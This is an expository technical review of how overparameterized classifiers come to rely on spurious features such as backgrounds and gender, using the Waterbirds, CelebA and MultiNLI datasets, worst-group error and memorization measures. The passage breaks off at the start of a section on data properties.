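# Overparameterization, Memorized Minority Examples and Reliance on Spurious Correlations

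## Spurious correlations, groups and worst-group error

A spurious correlation is a link between part of the input and the correct answer, or label, that holds in a model's training data but may not hold on new data. Photographs of gulls and ducks usually show water, so a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) can learn to recognise waterbirds largely by the water, and it will then tend to misclassify a duck on a lawn. The bird is the core feature, the part of the input that truly indicates the label. The background is the spurious feature, and its value, water or land, is the spurious attribute.

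Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, tied this problem to the size of modern models. An overparameterized model is larger than necessary to classify every training example correctly. Such a model, they argued, can rely on the water to classify most photographs and memorize the few that contradict it. It then gets every training photograph right but still fails on new photographs of the rare kind.

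### Waterbirds and its four groups

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset to study reliance on backgrounds. They cut birds out of one collection of photographs and pasted each onto a scene from another. The water backgrounds are oceans or natural lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo or broadleaf forests. Seabirds and waterfowl are labeled as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. In the training set, about 95% of waterbirds appear on water and about 95% of landbirds on land.

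A group is all the examples that share one label and one value of the spurious attribute, so Waterbirds has four groups. The bird matches the background in the two majority groups but not in the two minority groups. The training counts below come from *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024). The test errors are for one trained model and come from Sagawa, Koh and colleagues' slides for a talk on the 2020 paper, which has the same title as the talk.

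| Group | Training images | Share | Test error | Added to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land (majority) | 3,498 | 73.0% | 0.4% | 0.3 points |
| Waterbird on water (majority) | 1,057 | 22.0% | 5% | 1.1 points |
| Landbird on water (minority) | 184 | 3.8% | 21% | 0.8 points |
| Waterbird on land (minority) | 56 | 1.2% | 40% | 0.5 points |

The last column is each group's share times its error, and it sums to an average error of roughly 3%. The model misclassifies two in five waterbirds on land, but they add only half a percentage point to the average because there are so few of them. Anyone who saw only the average would therefore think the model excellent. In the extreme case, a classifier that ignored the bird and predicted the label from the background would misclassify all 240 minority images and no majority images. Its average accuracy on the 4,795 training images would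 still be 95%.

Researchers therefore report worst-group error, the highest test error of any group:

$$\mathrm{Err}_{\mathrm{wg}}(w)=\max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell_{0\text{-}1}(w;(x,y))\,\big|\,g\big]$$

Here w is the model's parameters, x is the input, y is the label and g is the group. The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The worst-group error in the table is 40%, so worst-group accuracy, which is 100% minus the error, is 60%.

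The average error also depends on how the groups are weighted. The Waterbirds test set splits each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds, with 642 waterbirds on land and 642 on water, because a handful of images would give too noisy an estimate for the rare groups. An unweighted mean over these test images would put the error of the model above at about 13%. Sagawa and colleagues instead weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training set, so that the average reflects the training mix, and later work on the dataset generally does the same.

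### Two less tidy datasets

CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs. The task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and the spurious attribute is gender. Of the 162,770 training images, 71,629 show women who are not blond, 66,874 men who are not blond, 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men. The dataset doesn't divide neatly into majority and minority groups, because most of the women are not blond either, so gender alone would be a poor guide to hair colour. However, 98% of the men are not blond, which makes being male strong evidence for the "not blond" label, and blond men are the only really small group.

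Each MultiNLI example is a pair of sentences, and the classifier decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The people who wrote the sentences often produced a contradiction by adding a negation, so the spurious attribute is whether the second sentence contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". Three labels and two attribute values make six groups. About 76% of the training pairs with a negation word are contradictions, though most contradictions contain no such word. In the smallest group, with 1,521 of 206,175 pairs, the second sentence contains a negation word and follows from the first.

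In their 2019 paper Sagawa and colleagues took standard networks that other researchers had already trained on large general datasets (ResNet50 for the images, BERT for the text) and trained them further on each of the three. The test accuracies were:

| Dataset | Smallest group | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land: 56 of 4,795 | 97.3% | 60.0% |
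| CelebA | Blond men: 1,387 of 162,770 | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI | Entailment with negation: 1,521 of 206,175 | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Every one of these models classified at least 99.9% of its worst group correctly on the training data, so the gap between groups appears only on new examples. The CelebA figure is also imprecise, because the test set has only 180 blond men and a single photograph changes the group's accuracy by more than half a percentage point.

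### Two training objectives

The models in that table came from empirical risk minimization (ERM), which is ordinary training. It looks for the parameters with the smallest average loss over all n training examples:

$$\hat R_{\mathrm{ERM}}(w)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(w;(x_i,y_i))$$

The loss ℓ is a smooth penalty that grows as the model's confidence in the right label falls. The formula does not distinguish between groups. Landbirds on land make up 73% of the terms and waterbirds on land about 1%, so a model that cannot fit every example does best on this measure by not fitting the waterbirds on land.

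Reweighting is the obvious repair. It divides each example's loss by the share of the training data that its group makes up, written p̂ with the group as subscript:

$$\hat R_{\mathrm{reweight}}(w)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\hat p_{g_i}}\,\ell(w;(x_i,y_i))$$

A group with share p̂ contributes n·p̂ terms, each multiplied by 1/p̂, so its total is the average loss within the group. The objective is then the sum of the group averages, and all groups count equally. On Waterbirds, a waterbird on land has a weight of about 86 and a landbird on land about 1.4, so one waterbird on land counts as much as about 62 landbirds on land. This weighting requires knowing the group of each training example, but not of the test examples.

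The 2020 argument is mainly about reweighted training. Sagawa and colleagues found that ERM gave high worst-group error at every model size they tried, so increasing the size could not make it much worse. Reweighting does lower worst-group error in small models, but increasing their size can raise it again.

### Interpolation and double descent

A model interpolates when it fits every training example correctly. Statisticians long treated this as a warning sign. In the classical account, a model that is too small misses real structure in the data, and one that is too large fits chance patterns in the training sample. Test error therefore follows a U-shaped curve as model size grows, and is lowest at an intermediate size.

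Neural networks did not seem to follow this. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced all the labels in CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones. Standard networks still reached zero or nearly zero training error, which they could only have done by memorizing the labels, since there was no pattern to learn. One of them scored 9.8% on test images, about the same as guessing. When trained on the true labels with the same settings, the same network also fitted the training set perfectly, but scored 85.8% on the test images. A perfect fit is therefore very little evidence of what a network has learned. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can reproduce any labelling of n examples with d input numbers each, so even fairly small networks can fit any set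 of labels.

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, combined the classical and modern behaviour of test error in one curve, which they named double descent. As the model grows, test error first follows the classical U, falling and then rising to a peak around the interpolation threshold, where the model is just large enough to fit the training set. It then falls again, often below the lowest point of the U. They showed this most clearly with a simple network whose first layer stays fixed at random values, trained on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. With 10,000 random features, the network fit the training images exactly but was useless on new ones, while with many more features it beat the best small model.

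Extra size can help even after training error reaches zero. Past the threshold, infinitely many parameter settings fit the data, and the learning rule in these experiments selects the one with the smallest weights. A larger model has more perfect fits, so the smallest weights among them can be smaller, which tends to make the function smoother. When Belkin and colleagues fit a curve through ten points, 40 random features gave a jagged line with a weight norm (the overall size of the weights) of about 695, while 4,000 features gave a smoother line with a norm of about 159. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, makes the general point that once many settings fit perfectly, the loss no longer determines which one is chosen. He also traces double descent back to at least 1989 and argues that it is not specific to neural networks.

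Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found double descent across a range of modern deep-learning tasks. However, *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that the effect is not expected when practitioners stop training early and generally does not show up in studies of how language models improve with size. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that double descent does not imply that larger models always generalize better.

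Still, many people concluded that adding parameters past the point of zero training error does not reduce accuracy and usually improves it. But that evidence concerned average test error, which on Waterbirds depends very little on the rarest group. If a model went from classifying every waterbird on land correctly to misclassifying all of them, its average error would rise by only 1.2 points, and a small improvement on landbirds could cancel out the increase.

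### The argument in five premises

A small model trained on the reweighted objective cannot fit every image. If it classifies by background, it gets the minority images wrong, and their large weights add heavily to the loss, so it reaches a lower loss by classifying by the bird. A large model can bring the loss to zero either by using the background and memorizing the images where the background misleads, or by using the bird and memorizing the images where the bird is hard to make out. On Waterbirds, using the background means memorizing about 240 images, or 5% of the training set, assuming that the backgrounds are easy to read. Using the bird requires less memorization only if the bird is an unreliable cue in fewer images than that.

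Sagawa and colleagues do not lay their reasoning out as a numbered list, but it comes to this:

1. An overparameterized model can fit every training example, whichever features it uses for most of them.
2. Many solutions fit the training data perfectly, so training error does not settle which of them training arrives at. The form of the model and the learning algorithm settle it.
3. Together these favour solutions that memorize few examples.
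4. If the majority groups are large enough, and the spurious feature is a cleaner signal than the core feature, then using the spurious feature and memorizing the minority examples takes less memorization than using the core feature.
5. Under those conditions, therefore, training arrives at a model that uses the spurious feature. What it memorized about the minority training examples is no help on new ones, and its error on the minority groups is high at test time.

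The random-label experiments make premise 1 hard to dispute for image networks, and premise 2 is generally accepted in work on double descent. Premise 3 is less well established. Sagawa and colleagues proposed it to explain their simulations, then proved a version of it for a simplified linear model. In that model, it follows from the same tendency towards small weights that Belkin and colleagues credit for the second descent. Premise 4 is a claim about the data, and if a dataset does not meet its conditions, the argument gives no reason to expect a larger model to do worse on the rare groups.

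## The 2020 experiments in which larger models did worse on the smallest groups

The claim that size can hurt rare groups rests on two experiments with real photographs, in which Sagawa and colleagues trained models of many sizes and recorded the error on each group. Their 2019 paper had given them reason to suspect size. In it, they trained large networks with group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which minimizes the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss, until the networks fitted almost every example. Worst-group accuracy was no higher than with ERM on CelebA and only 0.7 points higher on MultiNLI. It was about 17 points higher on Waterbirds, although the paper's text reports no improvement.

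Their explanation also applies to reweighting. If the loss on every training example is close to zero, so is the loss in every group, and changing how much each group counts can correct almost nothing. Group DRO did much better when strong regularization or early stopping kept the networks from fitting every training example. A small network can't fit every example either, so varying network size was a natural next step.

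### Two ways of varying the size

On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet10, a ten-layer member of a standard family of image networks, at widths from 1 to 96. The width sets the number of filters, the small pattern detectors that each layer slides across the image. Following Nakkiran and colleagues, they used k filters in the first group of layers of a network of width k, then 2k, 4k and 8k in the later groups. The standard ResNet18 has width 64. Since each filter needs weights for every filter in the layer before it, the number of weights grows roughly with the square of the width, so the widest network has several thousand times as many as the narrowest.

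Training lasted 50 epochs (passes through the data), with only the usual mild penalty on large weights. It did not use data augmentation, the common practice of randomly altering training images to make them harder to memorize. The reported errors are averages over the last ten epochs, which smooths out some of the fluctuation between epochs.

The Waterbirds experiment used a simpler model. Sagawa and colleagues passed each photograph through a ResNet-18 that had already learned from other images and whose weights they kept frozen. This turned the photograph into a list of numbers, x. They then computed m random features from the list and trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs a probability, on those features:

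$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{m}\beta_j\,\sigma(w_j^\top x)$$

Each w_j is a fixed random direction, and σ replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts only the coefficients β_j, and the sign of f(x) gives the predicted class, waterbird or landbird. The experiments varied the model size m from 1 to 10,000, which is about twice the number of training images.

Mei and Montanari (2019) point out in *The generalization error of random features regression* that a model of this kind is a two-layer network whose first layer has random weights. They derived its test error for regression and showed that it reproduces double descent. The model is convenient for studying size because m can grow while everything else stays the same. But a larger m doesn't let the model learn a better way of recognizing birds, because it can only use information already in the frozen network's output. In the CelebA experiment,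 a wider network can learn new features. "Larger" therefore means something different in the two experiments, and their agreement counts in favour of the result.

### What happened to the worst group

The main runs in both experiments used the reweighted objective. The last row of the table gives the control runs with ERM, which are in the appendix of the 2020 paper.

| | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
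| Size with the lowest worst-group test error | Width 1 | 90 random features |
| Worst-group training error at that size | 12.4% | 17.7% |
| Worst-group test error at that size | 25.6% | 26.6% |
| Worst-group test error of reweighted models with zero training error | Over 60% | 42.4% at best |
| Worst-group test error with ERM | Over 50% at every size | About 44% at best |

On CelebA, the narrowest network had the lowest worst-group error, 25.6%. The networks large enough to fit every training image had worst-group errors of over 60%, which means they misclassified more than 108 of the 180 blond men in the test set. On Waterbirds, an intermediate size did best, since a model with one or two random features can do very little. The model with 90 features had a worst-group error of 26.6%. Among the models that reached zero training error, even the best misclassified 42.4% of its worst group,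 or roughly 272 of the 642 test images of waterbirds on land.

Even the small models misclassified about a quarter of their worst group on new images, and their test error was higher than their training error by 13 points on CelebA and 9 on Waterbirds. So the rare groups were somewhat hard for models of every size. But in the large models, the gap between training and test error was more than 60 points on CelebA and at least 42 on Waterbirds.

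Average test error, which the rare groups barely affect, instead fell on both datasets as the models got larger. Someone choosing a model by its average error would therefore have picked a large one.

### What the ERM runs add

With ERM, worst-group error stayed above 50% on CelebA and never fell below about 44% on Waterbirds at any model size. The lowest average errors in these runs were 4.6% and 4.2%, respectively.

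Reweighting improved on ERM much more in small models than in large ones. On Waterbirds, the reweighted model with 90 features had an error about 17 points lower than the best ERM model. The reweighted models that fitted every training image had errors less than 2 points lower. On CelebA, the narrowest reweighted network had about half the error of the ERM networks, while the large reweighted networks did no better than ERM.

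The experiments therefore showed that increasing the size of a model can remove the benefit of reweighting, but not that it makes ordinary training worse. The finding matters most to people who have the group labels that reweighting requires, because reweighting the loss may barely help them if their network is large enough to fit every example.

### How later papers describe the result

This restriction to reweighted training is easy to miss. It isn't in the 2020 paper's title, and the abstract opens with the general statement that overparameterization can hurt test error on minority groups, adding only near the end that upweighting the minority fails. A headline in the slides for the talk explicitly limits the finding to "models trained with the reweighted objective".

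Later papers describe the 2020 result with varying precision. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, correctly tie the harm to reweighting and say that the effect of size under ERM "is less understood". *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) cites the 2020 paper for the looser statement that overparameterization may hurt test performance on minority groups. That statement is true, but a reader could easily take it to cover ordinary training.

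LaBonte and colleagues misstate the 2020 experiments. They write that the experiments used increasingly wide ResNet-18 networks on both Waterbirds and CelebA, and that worst-group accuracy fell under "class-imbalanced ERM", which is ordinary training without even an adjustment for the unequal numbers of the two labels. According to the 2020 paper, the network on CelebA was a ResNet10, and the ResNet-18 on Waterbirds stayed frozen while the number of random features grew. The harmful effect of size appeared with an objective that balances all four groups.

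The mistake matters because it makes the 2020 paper appear to contradict later work. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, found that larger models did no harm to the worst group under ERM. When they repeated the two 2020 set-ups with ERM, worst-group error fell somewhat with size and then levelled off. They describe the 2020 trend as one for reweighted models and present their own results as complementary, whereas LaBonte and colleagues' description would mean that one of the two papers was wrong. The ERM runs in both papers agree on the main point, that worst-group error is high in these set-ups whatever the model size.

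### Two observations that suggested memorization

Sagawa and colleagues based their explanation partly on the gap between training and test error in the smallest groups. The large models correctly classified every training image of blond men in CelebA and of waterbirds on land in Waterbirds, yet these groups had the highest test error. What a large model used to fit the 56 training images of waterbirds on land often didn't help it classify new ones. The 2020 paper informally calls this "memorizing" the minority examples.

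Taken alone, this observation has a more ordinary explanation. Any group with few training examples is harder to learn, and a model might rely on the bird throughout and still do badly on waterbirds on land because it has seen only 56 of them. The Waterbirds figure of 42.4% does not rule this out. The CelebA figure is harder to explain in this way, because a coin flip would misclassify only half of the blond men and the large networks misclassified over 60%. They must have been using something that points towards the wrong answer for these men, and the obvious candidate is gender, since 98% of the men in the training set are not blond. (Blond is also the rarer label among women, so a general lean towards "not blond" could account for part of the error.)

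The small models also learned a pattern that works for every group. The narrowest CelebA network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%, so it classified at least 74% of each group correctly, including blond men. The 90-feature Waterbirds model classified at least 73% of each group correctly. Classifiers that used only gender or background could not have done this, so the small models must have relied to a large extent on the hair and the bird.

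This makes the failure of the large models more puzzling, because they could have used the same pattern. A wide network can reproduce a narrow one if its extra weights are set to zero, and it can then use the spare capacity to memorize the training images that the narrow network gets wrong. So a lack of capacity cannot explain why the large models did worse.

Sagawa and colleagues' answer, set out in the five premises, is that training favours the solution that needs less memorization. The small models' training errors allow a rough check of whether copying a small model could require more memorization than relying on the background. On Waterbirds, the 90-feature model misclassified at most 17.7% of any group, so a large model that copied it would have to memorize at most about 850 training images, while one that relied on the background would have to memorize about 240.

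CelebA needs a slightly different comparison, because gender does little to predict women's hair colour. Suppose a model classifies women by their hair and labels every man "not blond". Among the men, it then has to memorize only the 1,387 who are blond. If it also classified men by their hair, but no more accurately than the narrowest network, it might have to memorize up to about 8,500 of them.

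These counts are compatible with the explanation but do not establish it. The 850 and 8,500 are upper limits, since the error in the other groups may have been much lower than in the worst one. A larger network would probably also recognize hair better than one with a single filter in its first layers, and would then have fewer images left to memorize. Researchers cannot directly set how reliable the bird or the hair is as a cue in real photographs, so Sagawa and colleagues used simulated data for the next step.

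## What it means to memorize a minority example

Sagawa and colleagues defined memorization formally only for a linear model. In a neural network, the word can mean at least three things. The network may fit an example, that is, output the right label after training. It may fit the example only because the example was in the training set. Or it may store what it needs to fit the example in a part that a researcher can find and switch off.

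A network can classify a minority example correctly without needing to train on it. If it recognizes ducks, it will get a photograph of a duck on a lawn right whether or not it trained on that photograph. If it did need to train on the photograph, it may have fitted it through tiny changes to millions of weights, in which case there would be no particular part to switch off to make it forget the photograph.

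### The leave-one-out score

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined a score that compares models trained with and without an example:

$$\mathrm{mem}(A,S,i)=\Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

A is the training procedure, S is the training set, and S with the superscript is S without example i. Each h is a model produced by A. The probabilities are taken over the randomness in training, such as the random starting weights. A score near 1 means that models get the example right if they train on it and wrong if they don't, while a score near 0 usually means that they get it right either way. Feldman suggests calling a label memorized if its score is above a fixed value, such as 0.5. The score depends on the training procedure and the rest of the data, so the same photograph could score 0 in a small network and 1 in a large one.

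Measuring memorization directly means retraining many times without each example. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) estimated that this would take millions of training runs for 50,000 examples. They instead trained a few thousand networks, each on a random 70% of the data, and compared the networks that had seen a given example with those that had not. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, about 32% of the training images had a memorization score of 0.3 or more. The high-scoring images were a mix of unusual and mislabelled ones. On Waterbirds, this method would also shrink the minority group, because a random 70% of the training set contains on average only 39 of the 56 waterbirds on land.

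Fitting an example with a high score can still be useful. Feldman considered data made up of many small subpopulations, where a learner cannot predict a subpopulation's label before seeing one of its members. If the training set contains only one example from a subpopulation, the learner can't tell whether that subpopulation will appear again, and does best to fit the example. In one calculation with 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples were the only ones from their subpopulation, and a learner that failed to fit them had an error about 7 percentage points above the optimum.

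Feldman and Zhang found the same effect in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They removed the training images that both had high memorization scores and noticeably improved accuracy on particular test images. Accuracy on those test images fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, and overall accuracy fell by 2.5 percentage points. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that fitting rare examples can also help with new combinations of their features.

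The 2020 argument depends on a narrower kind of memorization, in which the network fits a minority example through details that don't help on new examples from its group. The leave-one-out score cannot identify this kind of memorization. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorization research, points out that useful rare examples and mislabelled ones can have equally high scores. To distinguish them, one must also measure how much each example improves predictions on test examples.

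### Four hard cases

Suppose a network correctly outputs "waterbird" for each of these training images, all of which have a land background:

| Image | How the network fits it | Leave-one-out score | Value for new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical mallard | Recognizes the bird, having seen many similar ones | Near 0 | The same cue works |
| Typical mallard | Uses chance details of the photograph | Near 1 | None |
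| Duck in a rare pose | Learns the pose from this image | High | Helps with similar ducks |
| Meadowlark, a landbird with the wrong label | Learns an exception for the photograph or for the species | High or low | None, or harmful |

Of the four images, only the mallard that the network fits through chance details is clearly the kind of case the 2020 argument is about. Training accuracy can't distinguish it from the others, because the network fits all four. The leave-one-out score distinguishes it from the mallard that the network recognizes, but not from the duck in the rare pose.

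The score can also miss what examples do together, because it is computed by removing one example at a time. The 56 waterbirds on land may together have led the network to rely on the bird, yet each could score close to 0 because the other 55 remain. Similarly, two nearly identical photographs could both score close to 0 because one remains when the other is removed, even if the network fitted them through details that no other image shares.

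Waterbirds contains mislabelled meadowlarks. Only seabirds and waterfowl should count as waterbirds, but the "seabirds" listed in *Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features* (2021) include the Western Meadowlark, the Western Wood Pewee and the Eastern Towhee, which are all landbirds. A species table in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) still marks all three as "water". All three names contain the letters "tern", so an automatic search for terns, which are seabirds, probably caused the error.

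The bird photographs come from CUB, a collection that covers 200 species. If every species has about the same number of images, the Waterbirds training set contains about 24 of each, or 72 of the three mislabelled species. About 5% of those would be on land, so three or four of the 56 "waterbirds on land" probably show a landbird. There may be other errors too. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020) gives an error rate of about 4% for CUB's species labels, although confusing two kinds of gull would not change the waterbird label.

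How a network fits a mislabelled meadowlark on land depends on what it learned from the 23 or so meadowlarks on water. If it learned that meadowlarks are labelled "waterbird", it would predict that label for the one on land without training on it, and the image's memorization score would be near 0. If it classified the others by the water, both the bird and the background in the land image would suggest "landbird". It would then have to fit that image through chance details, and the score would be near 1.

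*MaskTune* (2022) reports worst-group accuracy of 80.8% for ERM on a corrected version of Waterbirds, while Sagawa and colleagues had reported 60% on the original. The correction fixed mislabelled species and removed images with several birds, which arose because some background photographs already had birds in them. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the labels, because the training set-ups also differed. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, got 81.2% on Waterbirds from ordinary training that balanced only the two labels, so training settings may matter as much as the label corrections. Still, some of the error on waterbirds on land probably reflects bad labels.

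### Why a gap in accuracy is not proof

An example left out of training is effectively a test example, so accuracy on left-out examples estimates test accuracy. Feldman used this to prove that, averaged over possible training sets, the mean leave-one-out score equals the test error minus the training error. The same reasoning works within a group. For blond men, the large CelebA networks had a gap of more than 60 points between test and training error, which implies a mean score of about 0.6 for the blond men in the training set.

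This holds only on average and only if the group's training and test images come from the same distribution. In a group of 56, a gap of a few points may also be chance. More seriously, the mean includes every example the network had to see in training to classify correctly, whatever it learned from that example. A network that relied only on the bird could still have a gap because it had seen too few waterbirds to recognize the odd-looking ones.

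The ERM model from the 2020 talk had a test error of 5% on waterbirds on water and 40% on waterbirds on land. A network that ignored backgrounds would do about equally well on both, so this model did use the background. It could still have learned something about birds from the minority images, and we can't tell from the gap in test error how much of each group's training accuracy came from useful features and how much from chance details.

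### Switching off channels

*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) looks for the parts of a network that hold the minority examples. The researchers trained a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, on Waterbirds with ERM. They then switched off individual channels (each the output of one filter) by setting their weights to zero, and measured how much the accuracy on each group's training images changed.

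They selected either the channels with the largest weights or, separately for each group, the channels where small changes affected the group's loss most. The main experiments switched off the top one, two or three channels in the whole network. Minority accuracy changed by up to 12.0 points, which corresponds to 22 of the 184 landbirds on water, while majority accuracy changed by at most 2.2 points.

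The table below shows how much accuracy changed, in percentage points and regardless of direction, for the channels with the largest weights. Each entry is the change in training accuracy, with the change in test accuracy in brackets where You and colleagues give it.

| Channels switched off | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on water | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
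| 1 | 1.0 (0.9) | 0.4 (0.2) | 4.9 (0.9) | 3.6 (1.3) |
| 2 | 0.6 (1.5) | 0.2 (0.6) | 3.1 (2.5) | 7.2 (0.3) |
| 3 | 0.9 (1.8) | 0.3 (0.2) | 1.6 (2.2) | 10.7 (0.3) |
| 5 | 3.7 | 1.3 | 20.7 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 4.1 | 1.4 | 20.0 | 9.1 |

You and colleagues also found that replacing the weights of the selected channels with random values had about the same effect as setting them to zero, while adding random noise to them generally had much less. For both methods, they report that minority training accuracy fell every time. On CelebA, switching off one to three channels changed the training accuracy on blond men by 9 to 10 points and on every other group by no more than about 5.

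These results may have a simpler explanation. If a network is less confident about minority images, almost any damage to it will change its answers on them more often. The obvious check is to switch off the same number of randomly chosen channels, but You et al. do not report doing this.

The test accuracies are a better control, because if low confidence fully explained the effect, switching off channels should affect new minority images about as much as training images. For waterbirds on land, switching off three channels changed training accuracy by 10.7 points and test accuracy by only 0.3. That looks like memorization, although 10.7 points is only six images. For landbirds on water, switching off the same three channels affected test accuracy slightly more than training accuracy.

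A bigger problem is that this network had not fitted the minority groups. Before any channels were switched off, it correctly classified only 47.8% of the landbirds on water and 69.6of the waterbirds on land in the training set, against more than 97% of each majority group. Its test accuracies on the two minority groups were 35.7% and 57.0%, only about 12 and 13 points lower. The 2020 argument is about networks that fit every training example, but this one misclassified 113 of its 240 minority training images. The experiment located at most part of what the network used to fit the other 127.

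The channels that You and colleagues found to be sensitive to minority examples were spread across many layers, including early ones. Feldman and Zhang also found that most memorization on CIFAR-100 happened before the last layer. When they kept the rest of a trained network fixed and retrained only its last layer on subsets of the data, just 38 training images had scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. In the 2020 Waterbirds experiment, by contrast, any memorization must have been in the coefficients on the random features, because the frozen network had never trained on the Waterbirds images.

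### Margins early in training

Fazla and Hashemi's signal comes from the course of training. The margin of an example is the network's output multiplied by the true label, coded as +1 or −1, so it is positive when the network is right and grows with its confidence. Fazla and Hashemi analysed how fast the expected margin grows at the very start of training:

$$\text{majority: }\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\beta_c+\beta_s(2p_{\mathrm{maj}}-1)\big]\qquad \text{minority: }\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\beta_c-\beta_s(2p_{\mathrm{maj}}-1)\big]$$

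β_c and β_s are the strengths of the core and spurious features, and p_maj is the majority fraction, the share of training examples in the majority groups. Both features push the margin of a majority example up, but in a minority example the spurious feature pushes it down. On Waterbirds p_maj is 0.95, so minority margins turn negative at first if the background is more than about 1.11 times as strong as the bird. If it is twice as strong, with β_c = 1 and β_s = 2, majority margins start growing at a rate of 1.4 and minority margins start falling at 0.4.

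The proof assumes an extremely wide network in which separate sets of weights process the bird and the background. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a similar result for a two-layer network on an artificial task. Early in training, the network's output comes to depend entirely on the spurious feature, and its margins on minority examples turn negative. The spurious feature then grows large enough to hinder learning of the core feature.

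Fazla and Hashemi score each image by its average loss over training, which earlier work had proposed as a less compute-intensive substitute for the leave-one-out score. They compute this average in two networks. One is trained to rely on the background, by giving more weight to images it already classifies easily, and the other is trained to focus on what the first misses. Images with a high average loss in the background network are the likely minority examples.

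Fazla and Hashemi evaluate the method mainly by training a new network on the selected images and measuring its accuracy, so its success at finding minority images is known only indirectly. When the method selected 10% of the Waterbirds training set, worst-group accuracy was 91.9%, compared with 62.2% for a random 10% and 92.7% for a random selection that used the true group labels to balance the groups. The method's selection must therefore include many minority images. But selecting the images with the highest scores on EL2N, a standard measure of image difficulty, gave 88.1%, so much of the benefit doesn't require two networks.

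An early negative margin identifies images whose labels conflict with their backgrounds. It isn't in itself a sign of memorization, because it appears before the network has fitted the example. A mallard on a lawn would have one whether the network later learned to recognize the mallard or relied on chance details of the photograph.

### Blurring images after training

Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, instead tests the network after training. The idea is that a network classifies most images by a shared rule, which should still work if the image is somewhat damaged, but classifies memorized images by details that are easily lost. Kumar trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds with ERM, blurred every training image by the same amount, and flagged the images whose predicted label changed.

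| Group | Training images | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 7.3% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 3.5% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 70.7% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 69.6% |

The test flagged 169 of the 240 minority images (70.4%) and 293 majority images. Only 36.6% of the flagged images were therefore from minority groups, though that is still about seven times their share of the training set. Kumar used the flags to rebalance the data and trained again, which raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%. Using the true group labels instead gave 85.8%. These results come from one dataset, one random seed and one level of blur.

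The flags clearly pick out minority images, but Kumar's interpretation of those images as memorized is less secure. Blurring removes fine detail and leaves large shapes and colours, so it probably obscures the bird more than the background. A network that recognized a duck on a lawn by its bill might also change its answer if blurring hid the bill but left the grass obvious. It would help to run the test on new minority images that the network classifies correctly, since it can't have memorized those. If its predictions changed just as often on the new images, the test would be detecting reliance on the bird. Kumar gives the rates only for training images.

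### Whether memorization causes the failure

Even if all these signals detect memorization, memorization might not be why a network fails on new minority images. In You and colleagues' experiment, switching off the one to three channels with the largest weights changed minority test accuracy by at most 2.5 points. If those channels hold memorized training images, removing them does not stop the network from relying on the background. In the 2020 argument, memorizing the exceptions does harm indirectly, by letting the network keep relying on the background. Testing this requires preventing memorization during training and checking whether the network learns to use the bird instead.

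You et al. tried something close to this. They trained the network further while making its internal features match those of a copy with 0.01% of its channels switched off, so that it could not depend on those channels alone. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 64.0% to 80.9%. But the extra training also changed the loss function and added random alterations to the images, either of which might have helped. The result also depended on how long this training ran. Stopping after 10 epochs instead of 20 gave 55.0%, which is worse than ERM. Kumar's improvement is just as hard to interpret, because giving minority images more weight can help whether or not the network had memorized them.

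The work on early margins suggests a different order of events. In those proofs, the network learns the background faster and so comes to rely on it before memorizing anything. The network would then memorize later, to fit the images for which the background predicts the wrong label, and its reliance on the background could be explained without a preference for memorizing fewer examples. The two accounts lead to different predictions about small networks, which could also learn the background first but could not memorize all the exceptions. None of the three studies of Waterbirds measured how memorization changes with network size.

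## Two properties of the data that decide the outcome

Whether a large model can memorize fewer examples by relying on the background depends on its training data. Sagawa and colleagues identified two properties that matter: how often the background agrees with the label, and how clearly the input shows the background compared with the bird. They built artificial data in which they could set each property separately, which is very hard to do with photographs.

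### The majority fraction and the information ratio

If n_maj of the n training examples lie in majority groups, the majority fraction is
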